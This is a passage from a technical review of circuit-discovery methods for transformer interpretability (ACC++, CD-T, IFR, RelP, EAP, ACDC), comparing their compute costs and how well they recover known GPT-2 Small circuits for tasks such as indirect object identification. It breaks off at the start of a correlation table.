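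ACC++ then removes candidates in order of their scores, recomputing the weight each time, and stops when the weight falls below a threshold τ. Removing A lowers Mary's weight to 0.731, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, ACC++ would select signals A and C. The actual threshold depends on how many tokens are available. For IOI it is 2.5 divided by that number, or about 0.18 at the end of a 14-token sentence. Franco and colleagues chose the factor by inspecting the distribution of attention weights, which bends between 1.5 and 2.5 times the equal share in the models they examined. A lower factor gives a larger circuit. ACC++ ranks the candidates only once, so the selected set is small but not necessarily the smallest possible.

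This removal resembles ablation, but it affects only the calculation of one head's attention. The model does not run again, so nothing downstream changes. The result shows that the head would have attended elsewhere without these signals, but not that the model's answer would have been different.

ACC++ builds a circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the logits of interest. It applies the procedure to each head among them, then to the heads that sent the selected signals, and repeats this until no heads are left. An edge in the circuit therefore means that one component helped direct another's attention. ACC++ traces the content that heads copy between tokens only where that content later affects attention. It also doesn't trace back through MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the decisive signal, the circuit includes the MLP but not the components that caused it to write that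 signal. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They trace one circuit per prompt from a single forward pass, without using a second prompt or averaging over a dataset.

The table compares what the four methods require. Passes are per prompt, or per pair of prompts for RelP. The last column is about reruns with some components altered.

| Method | Unit scored | Contrastive prompt needed? | Sign kept? | Passes needed | Altered reruns? |
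|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-T | An attention head, optionally at one token position | No matched pair, but averages over reference prompts | At the output; not at internal targets | About one forward pass per source head in each round | Yes, in the refinement step |
| IFR | An edge between token states, including what one head copies from one token | No; optional for comparison | No; opposing vectors score zero | One forward | No |
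| RelP | Any activation, such as a layer's attention or MLP output | Yes | Yes | Two forward, one backward | No |
| ACC++ | One component's output along one channel of a later head | No | Yes, for the effect on attention | One forward | No; it recomputes only the attention of single heads |

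## How much faster are they than patching?

Decomposition and relevance methods are much faster than ACDC but not clearly faster than EAP, which also counts as patching-based. The best-known speedups, about 100 times for IFR and "from hours to seconds" for CD-T, are both relative to ACDC. Running times also depend on the GPU, the code and the number of prompts, so counting how often each method runs the model is a useful step before comparing times.

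### Forward and backward passes

ACDC runs the model once for each edge it tests. In the graph that Conmy and colleagues use, GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate destinations. (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 432 fewer, exactly three per head, probably because they leave out the links from each head's own query, key and value to its output.) A GPU can process a batch of prompts at once, but each prompt still needs up to 33,000 forward passes. If each head counts as a single destination, the graph has about 11,600 edges.

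ACDC doesn't always test every edge. Once it has removed all the edges out of a node, the edges into that node can't affect the output, so the search can skip them. A high threshold removes more edges early, which shortens the search. Syed and colleagues write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but with one test per edge it grows only roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

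EAP and RelP need two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. A backward pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so this equals about four forward passes. EAP-IG needs a forward and a backward pass at each point on its path between the two prompts. IFR needs one forward pass and then compares stored vectors. For a 14-token sentence in GPT-2 Small, the attention heads produce 15,120 of these vectors (144 heads times 105 pairs of tokens), but comparing two vectors takes far less arithmetic than running the model.

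CD-T needs many forward passes. Its first round in GPT-2 Small takes 144 decompositions per prompt, and each takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Later rounds cover only the heads upstream of the new targets. If these rounds followed the manual IOI circuit, with targets as high as layer 11, then 8, then 6, they would take another 132, 96 and 72 decompositions, for a total of 444. This excludes the ablation runs in the refinement step. Scoring each head separately at 14 token positions raises the number of decompositions to 6,216 per prompt, or 155,400 for the 25 prompts that Hsu and colleagues used for IOI.

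| Method | Passes per prompt in GPT-2 Small | With components split over 14 token positions |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32,923 forward | Up to about 461,000 forward |
| CD-T | About 444 forward, plus refinement | About 6,200 forward, plus refinement |
| EAP and RelP (per pair) | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same |
| IFR | 1 forward | The same |

By this count, CD-T does up to 74 times less work than ACDC and about 100 times more than EAP. It does less work than ACDC largely because it scores heads instead of edges. Ordinary activation patching can also score heads. Patching all 144 heads one at a time takes 145 forward passes, including one to store the replacement activations. This is almost exactly as much work as CD-T's first round.

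### IFR: 5 seconds against 8 minutes

Ferrando and Voita report that IFR takes 5 seconds on the IOI task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, a ratio of 96 that they round to 100. They took the ACDC time from Conmy and colleagues rather than running ACDC themselves, so the two times come from different code and possibly different hardware.

The 8-minute figure also comes from a single run, in which Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from one sentence template, an NVIDIA A100 GPU and a fairly high threshold (τ = 0.0575). They did not separate the heads' queries, keys and values, which they say allowed the run to finish in 8 minutes. The result was a small circuit of nine heads, all of them in the manual circuit. Their larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, sometimes took several hours. IFR's 5 seconds would be about 2,000 times faster than a three-hour run.

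In its 8 minutes, ACDC finds a circuit specific to IOI. To isolate the task-specific heads with IFR, the user also has to run it on altered prompts, which should roughly double IFR's running time and reduce the speedup to about 48 times.

If forward passes took up all the run time, IFR would probably be thousands of times faster than ACDC, because it runs the model once and ACDC may run it more than 10,000 times. IFR must therefore spend most of its 5 seconds scoring edges and building graphs, which better code could speed up.

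### CD-T: seconds against hours

Hsu and colleagues timed CD-T, EAP and ACDC on an A100, using the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. Unlike Ferrando and Voita, they ran the competing methods themselves. CD-T finished in seconds, while ACDC often took hours. They ran all three methods on whole attention heads, because splitting heads by token position would have made ACDC impractically slow. Conmy and colleagues had avoided that split for the same reason on the docstring task, where the prompts are long.

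Hsu and colleagues averaged the running time over a range of thresholds, which probably makes the gap look larger than it would be between CD-T and one well-chosen ACDC run. For ACDC, such a range is likely to include low thresholds, which keep many edges and take longest. Conmy and colleagues needed these slow runs to draw complete accuracy curves, but didn't expect them to matter much for finding circuits.

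The measured speedup also depends on whether ACDC tested edges or heads. Hsu and colleagues describe their baselines as node-level patching. But if ACDC had tested only 144 heads, it would have needed about as many passes as CD-T's first round and could hardly have taken hours. ACDC probably still tested edges, and Hsu and colleagues then read the heads off the resulting graph. If so, much of the speedup comes from testing heads instead of edges.

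### ACDC's running time varies widely

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 3,322 seconds (55 minutes) for ACDC, 66 seconds for EAP and 25 seconds for CD-T on IOI in GPT-2 Small, including the time to evaluate the circuits. Published times for ACDC on this model and task range from 8 minutes to several hours.

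In *Query Circuits* (2025), ACDC took about 5 hours on an A100 to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. That model has about six times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but its 36 layers of 20 heads give it about 810,000 edges, or 25 times as many. Each edge took only about 22 milliseconds to test, so the run was slow because there were so many edges. The paper attributes the time to two forward passes per edge, but Conmy and colleagues store the activations from the altered prompt once at the start, so each test needs only one pass.

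*PAHQ* (2025) cuts ACDC's running time by up to 80% by doing part of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision. An 80% cut would reduce IFR's speedup over ACDC from 96 times to about 19 times if IFR's own running time stayed the same.

Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then using ACDC only on the edges that EAP keeps. If EAP keeps 1,000 edges, ACDC needs at most 1,000 tests instead of 32,923. On the docstring task, the combination recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone. It would be a more demanding baseline for CD-T and IFR than ACDC on the full graph.

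The computation needed for ACDC, CD-T and EAP also grows in proportion to the number of prompts, although a GPU can reduce the added time by processing prompts together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) compares methods on up to 100,000 prompts. ACDC became too slow, while EAP remained fast. Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, had the shortest running time at 100,000 prompts. But as *PAHQ* points out, it always processes 3,000 small batches, whatever the size of the dataset, so its running time hardly grows. Most circuit discovery uses far fewer prompts. Hsu and colleagues found that 10 to 100 were enough for stable results.

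### Little or no gain over EAP

Hsu and colleagues found that EAP and CD-T had similar running times, though they plotted the times on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold or threefold difference looks small. Even a threefold difference would be surprisingly small for methods whose pass counts differ by a factor of about 100. One reason may be that a GPU can process many decompositions in parallel. Another may be that a forward pass through GPT-2 Small is so short that fixed overhead, such as preparing the data and storing activations, takes up most of the running time.

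CD-T's clearest practical advantage is that it can score heads at individual token positions, which Hsu and colleagues say EAP does not support, but this seems to be a limitation of EAP's implementation. The activation change and the gradient that EAP multiplies exist at every position, so a program could keep the scores separate instead of adding them up, provided the paired prompts line up token by token. This would need no extra passes, whereas CD-T needs 14 times as many for a 14-token sentence. An experiment by Seth and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B shows that finer detail adds little time to a gradient method. EAP took 82 seconds to score 528 heads and MLPs, and 77 seconds to score 1.2 million individual neurons and head channels.

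RelP takes the same number of passes as attribution patching, so it is no faster than attribution patching or EAP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues claim that it is more accurate for the same amount of computation. They do claim that it is faster than integrated gradients, the averaging technique behind EAP-IG. They compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), scoring features that a separate network had extracted from the activations. Integrated gradients used 10 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needed at least 20 passes, while RelP needed three. They did not report the difference in seconds.

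*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves gradient estimates in another way, by adding a second-order correction that accounts for how the gradient itself changes. Correcting every component of Pythia-410M raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, but correcting only the edges whose estimates looked unreliable added at most 20% to EAP's running time, an increase that RelP avoids.

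IFR should be slightly faster than EAP, because it needs one forward pass while EAP needs the equivalent of four. But the time IFR spends scoring edges could easily cancel this out, and Ferrando and Voita timed IFR only against ACDC.

Differences of this size matter little in most studies, because testing a circuit often takes longer than finding it. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, evaluating circuits at 10 sizes took 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method had found them. Saving 30 seconds on the search would shorten such an experiment by about 2% to 4%. The saving would matter more in a study that needed a separate circuit for each of thousands of prompts.

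### Memory

EAP is fast but can use a lot of memory. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found EAP the fastest of the methods it compared, but EAP needed more than 10 times as much memory as the paper's own method, which trains a mask over the model's components in under 6 minutes. EAP needed this much memory mainly because the EAP program loaded the whole dataset as one batch. In GPT-2 Small, the outputs of all the heads, the MLPs and the embedding take up about 7 megabytes for one 14-token prompt, so a batch of 1,000 prompts needs about 7 gigabytes for these outputs alone.

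Smaller batches solve this problem but take longer. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) ran EAP on GPT-2 Medium one prompt at a time and combined the results of 32 prompts, which took about a minute on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Even with a single prompt, however, gradient methods have to store intermediate values from every layer for the backward pass.

CD-T has no backward pass. Hsu and colleagues estimate that one decomposition uses less than three times the memory of an ordinary forward pass, mostly because it stores the relevant and irrelevant parts separately. Running many decompositions in parallel makes CD-T faster but multiplies this memory use. IFR's memory use depends on prompt length, because each head produces a vector for every pair of tokens. A 1,000-token prompt in GPT-2 Small has about 72 million of these vectors, which would take up more than 200 gigabytes, so a program has to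 score them in portions.

### Thresholds and contrastive prompts

All these methods need a cutoff that determines the size of the circuit, and researchers usually try several. With EAP or RelP, trying another cutoff takes almost no extra compute, because the scores stay the same and only the number of components kept changes. IFR can likewise retrace its graph from stored importances. ACDC has to repeat its search for each new cutoff, because every decision depends on the edges it has already removed. CD-T can reuse its first round, but a different cutoff selects different heads as the targets for the next round.

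CD-T also has more settings than the others, such as how many heads to select in each round and how to prune them afterwards. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge spending some effort tuning these. The distribution of scores varied so much that they left finding a generally valid cutoff to future work. Their running times don't include the time spent on tuning.

Writing contrastive prompts can take much longer than any of these computations, and for gradient methods the two prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. Ferrando and Voita consider both this human effort and the results' dependence on the chosen template major drawbacks of patching. Seth and colleagues call the effort the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a few standard tasks. Their program automates part of the work by filling templates from a table of examples and discarding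 pairs of unequal length. In a test with 334 pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request to a chatbot, it kept 265.

RelP does not avoid this work, and IFR avoids it only when used to explain a prediction as a whole. Seth and colleagues list CD-T among the methods that run on unaltered prompts alone, but Hsu and colleagues took its averages from altered prompts. For a new task, a researcher would have to write similar prompts or use averages over ordinary text, which might give different scores.

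None of these methods automates the whole study. Conmy and colleagues split the search for a circuit into choosing a behaviour and a dataset, deciding how finely to divide the model, and patching. ACDC automates only the patching, and faster methods speed up the same step. Researchers still have to work out what the selected heads do.

### Larger models

The compute each method needs grows at a different rate as models get larger. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads. Counted the same way as for GPT-2 Small, it has about 1.6 million edges for ACDC to test. CD-T's first round would take 1,024 decompositions per prompt, each needing far more compute than in GPT-2 Small. EAP and RelP would still need three passes and IFR one. CD-T's advantage over ACDC should therefore increase with model size, and so should EAP's advantage over CD-T.

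Published experiments show that the methods that need few passes work at this scale. Ferrando and Voita applied IFR to 1,000 sentences in Llama 2 7B, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on models up to Qwen2 7B. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models with 256 prompts. The run took 86 seconds for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small and 366 seconds for IOI in Phi-2, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Phi-2 is about 23 times larger than GPT-2 Small, but its run took only about four times as long, which suggests that fixed overhead makes up much of the time on small models.

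There is less evidence for CD-T. Hsu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small and the four-layer docstring model. Seth and colleagues also used it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so it can run at that size, but they compared its running time with those of EAP and ACDC only on GPT-2 Small. CD-T and EAP had similar running times on that model, which has 144 heads, but this is weak evidence about how they would compare on models with a thousand or more.

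Edge Pruning has been applied to a larger model than any of these. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that it scales to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code.

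## Which known heads do they recover, and which do they miss?

ACDC and EAP are the baseline for this comparison because the papers that introduced them (Conmy et al. and Syed et al., respectively) tested them on the manual circuits. Precision and recall describe the result of such a test. Precision is the share of the components a method finds that belong to the manual circuit, and recall is the share of the manual circuit that the method finds.

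ACDC's best-known results have perfect precision and low recall. On greater-than, Conmy and colleagues report that it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of them in the manual circuit. They list 262 edges for that circuit, so the recall is 26%. In the eight-minute run on IOI, ACDC found nine of the 26 heads and no others, a recall of 35%. A lower threshold recovers more of the circuit but also includes edges from outside it. Conmy and colleagues also note that ACDC misses whole classes of components, such as the negative name movers. If the user scores circuits by logit difference, ACDC drops these heads because they lower Mary's logit, so removing them improves the score.

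Syed and colleagues found that, averaged over the tasks, EAP's ranking of edges agreed with the manual circuits better than ACDC's did. EAP scores some edges too high because it overestimates the effect of a patch where the response is concave (each further step in the same direction adds less). Syed and colleagues also point out that researchers can only run this kind of test on tasks they already understand. Agreement on three well-studied behaviours is at best indirect evidence about a new one.

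These comparisons were of edges, which are so numerous that a low error rate can still mean many errors. The IOI reference includes 1,041 edges and excludes 31,882. A cutoff that wrongly admits just 3% of the excluded edges adds 956, almost as many as the reference has. Hsu and colleagues compared heads instead when they tested CD-T against ACDC and EAP, so their scores for the two older methods aren't comparable with the original ones.

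### What an AUC of 0.97 allows

Hsu and colleagues measured agreement with the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC). The curve plots the share of reference heads in the circuit against the share of other heads in it as the method's cutoff loosens. The area under it equals the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen reference head above a randomly chosen other head. It is 1 if every reference head ranks above every other head, and about 0.5 if the order is random.

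On IOI there are 26 reference heads and 118 others, which make 3,068 pairs of one reference head and one other head. An AUC of 0.97 means that about 92 of these pairs are in the wrong order. If all 92 errors involve the same reference head, the top 26 heads still include the other 25 reference heads. But if the ranking has 17 reference heads, then ten others, then the last nine reference heads, it has 90 errors and the AUC is again 0.97, but a circuit of the top 26 heads contains nine wrong ones. Nine is the maximum at this AUC, because ten wrong heads in the top 26 would produce at least 100 errors.

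CD-T reached an average AUC of 97% over the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks. Hsu and colleagues plot the AUC for each task but give only the average as a number. They write that ACDC had no advantage on any task and that EAP did slightly worse than CD-T on IOI and greater-than, which implies that EAP kept up with CD-T on docstrings. They scored only attention heads and left all the MLPs in place.

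The loosest CD-T cutoff tested, the 90th percentile, keeps about 14 heads per round in GPT-2 Small and about three of the 32 heads in the docstring model. The curve is therefore measured only for fairly small circuits and interpolated from there up to the full model. Each cutoff also changes the targets of later rounds, so the circuits need not come from a single fixed ranking. The 92 pairs illustrate the score and are not a count of actual mistakes.

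The IOI reference list that Hsu and colleagues print also contains an error. It includes head 11.0, which isn't in the manual circuit, and omits 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. They name 11.10 correctly elsewhere in the same appendix, so this may be only a misprint. If their code used the same list, it penalised every method that found 11.10. A method that ranked all the heads perfectly, with 11.10 first and 11.0 last, would have had 143 pairs of heads marked wrong and an AUC of 0.95 instead of 1. The error would probably have lowered CD-T's score, since CD-T finds 11.10.

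### IOI, class by class

The average AUC doesn't show which heads CD-T finds. For IOI, Hsu and colleagues also went through the circuit in stages and named the heads that stood out at each stage. The table compares these heads with the manual circuit.

| Class | Heads they name | Heads they don't name |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | None |
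| Backup name movers | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Previous-token heads | 4.11, and 2.2 as "a top contender" | None |

That makes 17 of the 26 heads, counting 2.2. The list covers only the heads that stood out, so some of the other nine may have had moderately high scores.

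CD-T does best near the output. Its first round, which scores every head by its relevance to the answer, alone identified all the name movers and both negative name movers; ACDC misses the negative ones. Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's higher AUC to finding negative heads and supporting heads such as the backup name movers. The evidence is clear for the negative heads, but CD-T found only three of the eight backup heads.

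CD-T recovers three backup name movers (10.2, 10.6 and 10.10), which is more than one might expect without an ablation. These heads probably write something about the names even when the name movers are intact, and CD-T can detect that. It would miss a head that writes nothing until the name movers are removed.

The next stage targeted the name movers at the last token. CD-T gave high scores to three of the four S-inhibition heads and to several other heads, outside the manual circuit, which Hsu and colleagues describe as "relevant-looking contenders". Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing the name movers' queries. When Hsu and colleagues computed relevance to the queries, keys and values separately, the plots all looked similar, so CD-T indicates which heads matter to the name movers but not how they influence them.

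The results become less clear further from the output. With the S-inhibition heads as targets, CD-T found three of the four induction heads, but it gave a high score to 5.10 instead of 6.9. It also found the duplicate-token head 3.0. When the induction heads became the targets, head 3.0 scored so high that it hid the other two duplicate-token heads in the plot. CD-T's automatic search might still select those two, because a percentile cutoff depends on a head's rank, not the size of its score. At the token after the first "John", CD-T identified 4.11 as relevant to the induction heads, along with 2.2, which scored nearly as high, and some unknown heads.

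Hsu and colleagues got these results by partly following the manual analysis, from which they took the target heads and the token positions to inspect, instead of running their automatic search. In a 14-token sentence, looking only at the right position rules out 93% of the 2,016 combinations of head and position. The results show that CD-T's scores mostly fit the manual account, but they are weaker evidence that CD-T would find the same heads unaided. In a 2026 test by other researchers, CD-T's IOI circuit shared no heads with the manual one.

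CD-T can also return circuits much smaller than the manual circuit. The IOI circuit that Hsu and colleagues chose as best by faithfulness contains 0.4% of the nodes, where each head at each token position is a separate node. That is about eight nodes for a 14-token sentence, or 12 for a 20-token one, so such a circuit must leave out more than half of the manual circuit's 26 heads, however high the method's AUC.

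### Docstrings and greater-than

CD-T's final docstring circuit, as printed by Hsu and colleagues, contains nine different heads: 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6. Five of them are among the eight heads of the manual circuit, including the two that copy the answer (3.0 and 3.6) and the one that selects it (1.4). CD-T missed the other three (0.2, 0.4 and 2.0). The two circuits contain 12 different heads in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 5/12, or 0.42. Nine heads chosen at random from the model's 32 would share only two or three with the manual circuit, for an overlap of about 0.15.

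CD-T agrees better with a larger reference circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak noticed that adding three more heads (0.1, 1.0 and 2.3) improved their circuit, and CD-T had found all three. The larger circuit has 11 heads and includes all of CD-T's nine except 0.0, which raises the Jaccard overlap to 8/12, or 0.67. However, the AUC calculation used the original eight-head list, so the three added heads counted as mistakes.

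These figures are slightly uncertain because the printed list has ten entries but includes 1.4 twice. Hsu and colleagues give the circuit's size as 31.3% of the model, which is ten of 32 heads, so one of the 1.4 entries is probably a misprint for a tenth head. If that head is one of the three that seem to be missing, the overlap is 0.50 with the manual circuit and 0.75 with the augmented one. If it belongs to neither circuit, the overlaps fall to 0.38 and 0.62.

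On the docstring task, CD-T's final circuit probably doesn't match the ranking behind its AUC, because the circuit also depends on the number of rounds and the pruning. If its nine heads were simply the top nine in that ranking, the four that aren't in the manual circuit would all rank above the three manual-circuit heads it misses. At least 12 of the 192 pairs of a manual-circuit head and another head would then be in the wrong order, which would limit the AUC to 0.94. For the average across tasks to be 97%, the other two tasks would need an average AUC of almost 0.99, which seems less likely.

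On greater-than, Hsu and colleagues used a reference list of eight heads, the seven described earlier plus 6.1. CD-T's circuit also has eight heads (5.5% of 144), but they don't name them. Each reference head accounts for an eighth of the AUC, so ranking one of them last would reduce a perfect AUC to 0.875. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the two circuits are not directly comparable, because CD-T's keeps every MLP while the manual circuit leaves most of them out.

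### IFR finds the known heads and many others

Ferrando and Voita tested IFR by counting how often each head appears in the graphs for a set of prompts. On IOI, most of the frequent heads were known from the manual circuit, but several that Wang and colleagues had not included also appeared in nearly every graph. Ferrando and Voita then ran IFR on the altered sentences with three different names and subtracted those frequencies from the original ones. This removed the additional heads, which were just as active when no name was repeated. Ferrando and Voita think these heads have a general function that the model needs for any prediction of this kind.

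They show the match in colour-coded plots but don't calculate precision, recall or AUC, so their results can't be compared numerically with CD-T's. They report similar routes for IOI and greater-than in OPT-125M, a Meta model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 Small.

The subtraction also removed the previous-token heads, which are in the manual circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are important for both kinds of sentence and not specific to IOI. But a head can be equally active on two prompts and carry different information. At the token after the first "John", a previous-token head records that "John" came before, while in an altered sentence with other names it records a different name. The head appears in IFR's graphs for both sentences, so the difference in frequency is close to zero. Patching replaces one name with the other, which prevents the induction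 heads from detecting that "John" has occurred before. Wang and colleagues could therefore find a large effect where IFR finds almost no difference.

The same distinction matters for the greater-than task. IFR again ranked the known heads among the most important, along with many others. When Ferrando and Voita switched to the altered prompts of Hanna, Liu and Variengien, in which the start year ends in 01, nearly all the same heads stayed important. With years ending in 00, the greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita argue that a start year ending in 01 still requires the model to compare numbers, since 00 would be a wrong continuation, and they take the difference between the 01 and 00 results as evidence that patching is fragile.

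The result shows that the contrast matters, but it doesn't clearly contradict the manual circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that the heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and that replacing "32" with "01" along these paths changes which years the model prefers. They didn't claim that the heads are inactive when the start year is 01, and heads that carry "01" would appear just as active under IFR. The explanation for 00 is also incomplete. If only later years count as valid, a start year of 01 allows 98 of the 100 possible endings, and 00 allows 99. The need to compare numbers is almost the same in both cases, so the drop in the heads' importance may have more to do with how GPT-2 represents years ending in 00.

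### Are the extra heads errors?

CD-T and IFR both give high scores to heads that are missing from the manual circuits. Precision and AUC count every such head as a mistake, but some of them probably contribute to the behaviour.

Some of the extra heads may do work that both prompts of a contrastive pair require, such as making GPT-2 expect a name, and patching cancels out that work. Such a head may explain why the model predicts a name instead of "the" or "him", but it doesn't explain why the model chooses "Mary" over "John", so whether it belongs in the IOI circuit depends on which of these the circuit is meant to explain.

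Patching can also miss one of two heads that do the same job, while a decomposition attributes some of the effect to both. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 on the IOI task. Like ACC++, its method breaks a head's attention score into a few directions and traces which earlier heads write to them. The small set of heads it selected for each head generally included those already known to influence that head. It also found redundant paths that earlier studies had not described, and intervening on the traced paths generally affected the model's ability to do the task. The three additional docstring heads are another example, since the researchers who built the manual circuit independently found that including them helped.

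A large contribution to an activation doesn't guarantee an effect on the answer. IFR can't detect when later components don't use a contribution, and CD-T's attention rule can give credit to a head whose output the next head barely attends to. Head 5.10 could be a real part of the IOI circuit that patching missed, or a by-product of CD-T's rules. Hsu and colleagues don't report an experiment that removes the head to test this.

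Comparing ACC++ with its predecessor, ACC, gives direct evidence that some extra components are by-products of the method. ACC used a linear substitute for the softmax and selected directions and components separately. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, its circuits averaged 688 nodes. ACC++, which uses the actual softmax, needed 87 to account for the same kind of attention decisions. In GPT-2 Small, the number fell from 205 to 85. Franco and colleagues conclude that many of ACC's components were spurious. Their test concerns attention, not the final answer, but it shows that an approximation inside a decomposition can more than double the size of a circuit.

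Ablating the disputed heads would help settle such cases, although a head with a backup could again seem unimportant. It would be best to ablate the heads both one at a time and together. If ablating the whole group hurts performance much more than the individual results suggest, the heads were probably compensating for each other.

### Ranking components one at a time

*Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) compared several ways of finding circuits in a model for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numbers. The aim was to find which parts of the model's encoder make it write a particular operator, such as a sine. The paper's own method, PATCHES, uses an evolutionary algorithm to try many combinations of components, with the rest replaced by average activations. For the sine, it found a circuit of 57 components that kept the right operator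 among the model's top three choices every time. The comparison addresses a different question from the earlier evidence against decomposition, though it may look like further evidence of the same kind.

They then tried what they call direct logit attribution. They ranked the components by how much each one affected the score for the sine, then added them back in that order to a fully patched model. The first 50 components brought no improvement, and the circuit needed almost all of them to match the full model. They conclude that direct logit attribution is a poor tool for finding circuits and mainly captures correlations.

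The name usually refers to a decomposition. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can multiply each output by the model's final weight matrix to see how much it contributes to each logit, without changing anything in the model. Van Breda and Acar instead ranked components by patching out one at a time and measuring the change in the logit. Their experiment therefore compares scoring components individually by patching with searching for a combination of patches that works. It doesn't test whether patching is better than decomposition.

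The problem it exposes could still affect decomposition methods, because they also score components individually. If a behaviour needs many components together, even accurate individual scores may be poor at identifying the smallest working circuit. This could be worse in the symbolic regression model than in GPT-2 Small, because the regression circuits contained 40% to 78% of the model's components, while the IOI circuit contained 26 of 144 heads. CD-T partly guards against the problem by running ablation tests after each round, but IFR has no such step.

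### ACC++ and the problem of a single reference

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ against reference circuits for IOI, greater-than and a pronoun task, in which the model chooses between "he" and "she". They used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M for all three tasks and Gemma-2 2B for IOI and pronouns. Besides precision and recall, they calculated F1, an average of the two that is low if either is low. For example, ACDC's nine-head IOI circuit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.35, so its F1 is 0.51.

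ACC++ circuits reportedly overlap highly with those from path patching, edge pruning, ACDC and EAP, with scores comparable to ACC's. The scores appear only in plots, so they can only roughly place ACC++ in the same range as the patching-based methods, not rank the methods more finely.

The test follows the procedure for the original ACC. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella used the first circuit reported for each task and model as the reference. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, that is the manual circuit of Wang and colleagues. For a model that nobody has studied by hand, the first reported circuit may come from an automated method. The scores would then measure how far two automated methods agree, with the older one treated as correct by definition.

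The ACC++ results also raise doubt about using one reference circuit for all IOI sentences. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence in a large set that combined 15 wordings with two name orders. They then grouped together circuits that shared many edges using the same channels. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

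Their explanation centres on head 9.9, one of the three name movers. If a sentence begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and Jack then gives something away, the right answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark that name with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to find it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is the first name, so the signal would point to the wrong one. In sentences of that kind, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about structure and repetition. The labels come from another language model and are only suggestive, but head 9.9 receives different signals in the two kinds of sentence however those signals are labelled.

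Averaging a circuit over both orders can hide this difference, because an edge that matters only when the right answer comes second might have an average effect too small to pass a cutoff. The averaged circuit may also contain edges that never work together on any single sentence, so a method that traces one sentence at a time could miss part of the reference circuit and still be right about that sentence. The choice of test sentences also matters. Conmy and colleagues used a single sentence template for their eight-minute run, while Hsu and colleagues mixed several, so the two groups may have been looking for partly different circuits.

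A list of heads, like the one Hsu and colleagues used to test CD-T, is a more stable reference than a list of edges, though it leaves out the part of the mechanism that changes from one sentence to the next. Head 9.9 is active in both kinds of sentence, and Franco and colleagues found that many other signals also stay the same. In an earlier version of the work, they compared circuits by their heads and MLPs, then by their edges, and then by edges and channels together. The groups became more distinct at each step. They found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model, where sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

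## How closely do relevance scores match the effects that patching measures?

Overlap with a manual circuit tests only which components a method includes. A more direct test is to patch every component in turn, measure how much the output changes, and compare each result with the method's score for that component. This needs no reference circuit, so researchers can run it on any model small enough to patch thoroughly. It suits RelP best, because RelP's formula estimates the effect of a patch. IFR and ACC++ measure other things, so a poor match with patching would not necessarily count against them.

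### Eight models on IOI

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran this test on eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, with 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The original prompts came from three similar templates and resembled "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The second prompt in each pair swapped the names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, the outputs of whole attention layers, and the outputs of MLPs. They summed the relevance scores over the entries of each vector to get one score per layer and token position. For a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, this gives 180 MLP scores to compare with 180 measured effects.

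The comparison used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It ignores scale, so scores that are all twice the measured effects still have a correlation of 1. This doesn't matter for ranking components, but even highly correlated scores may not reliably predict how far the logits will move.

The table gives the correlation with activation patching for attribution patching (AtP) and for RelP.

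| Model | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
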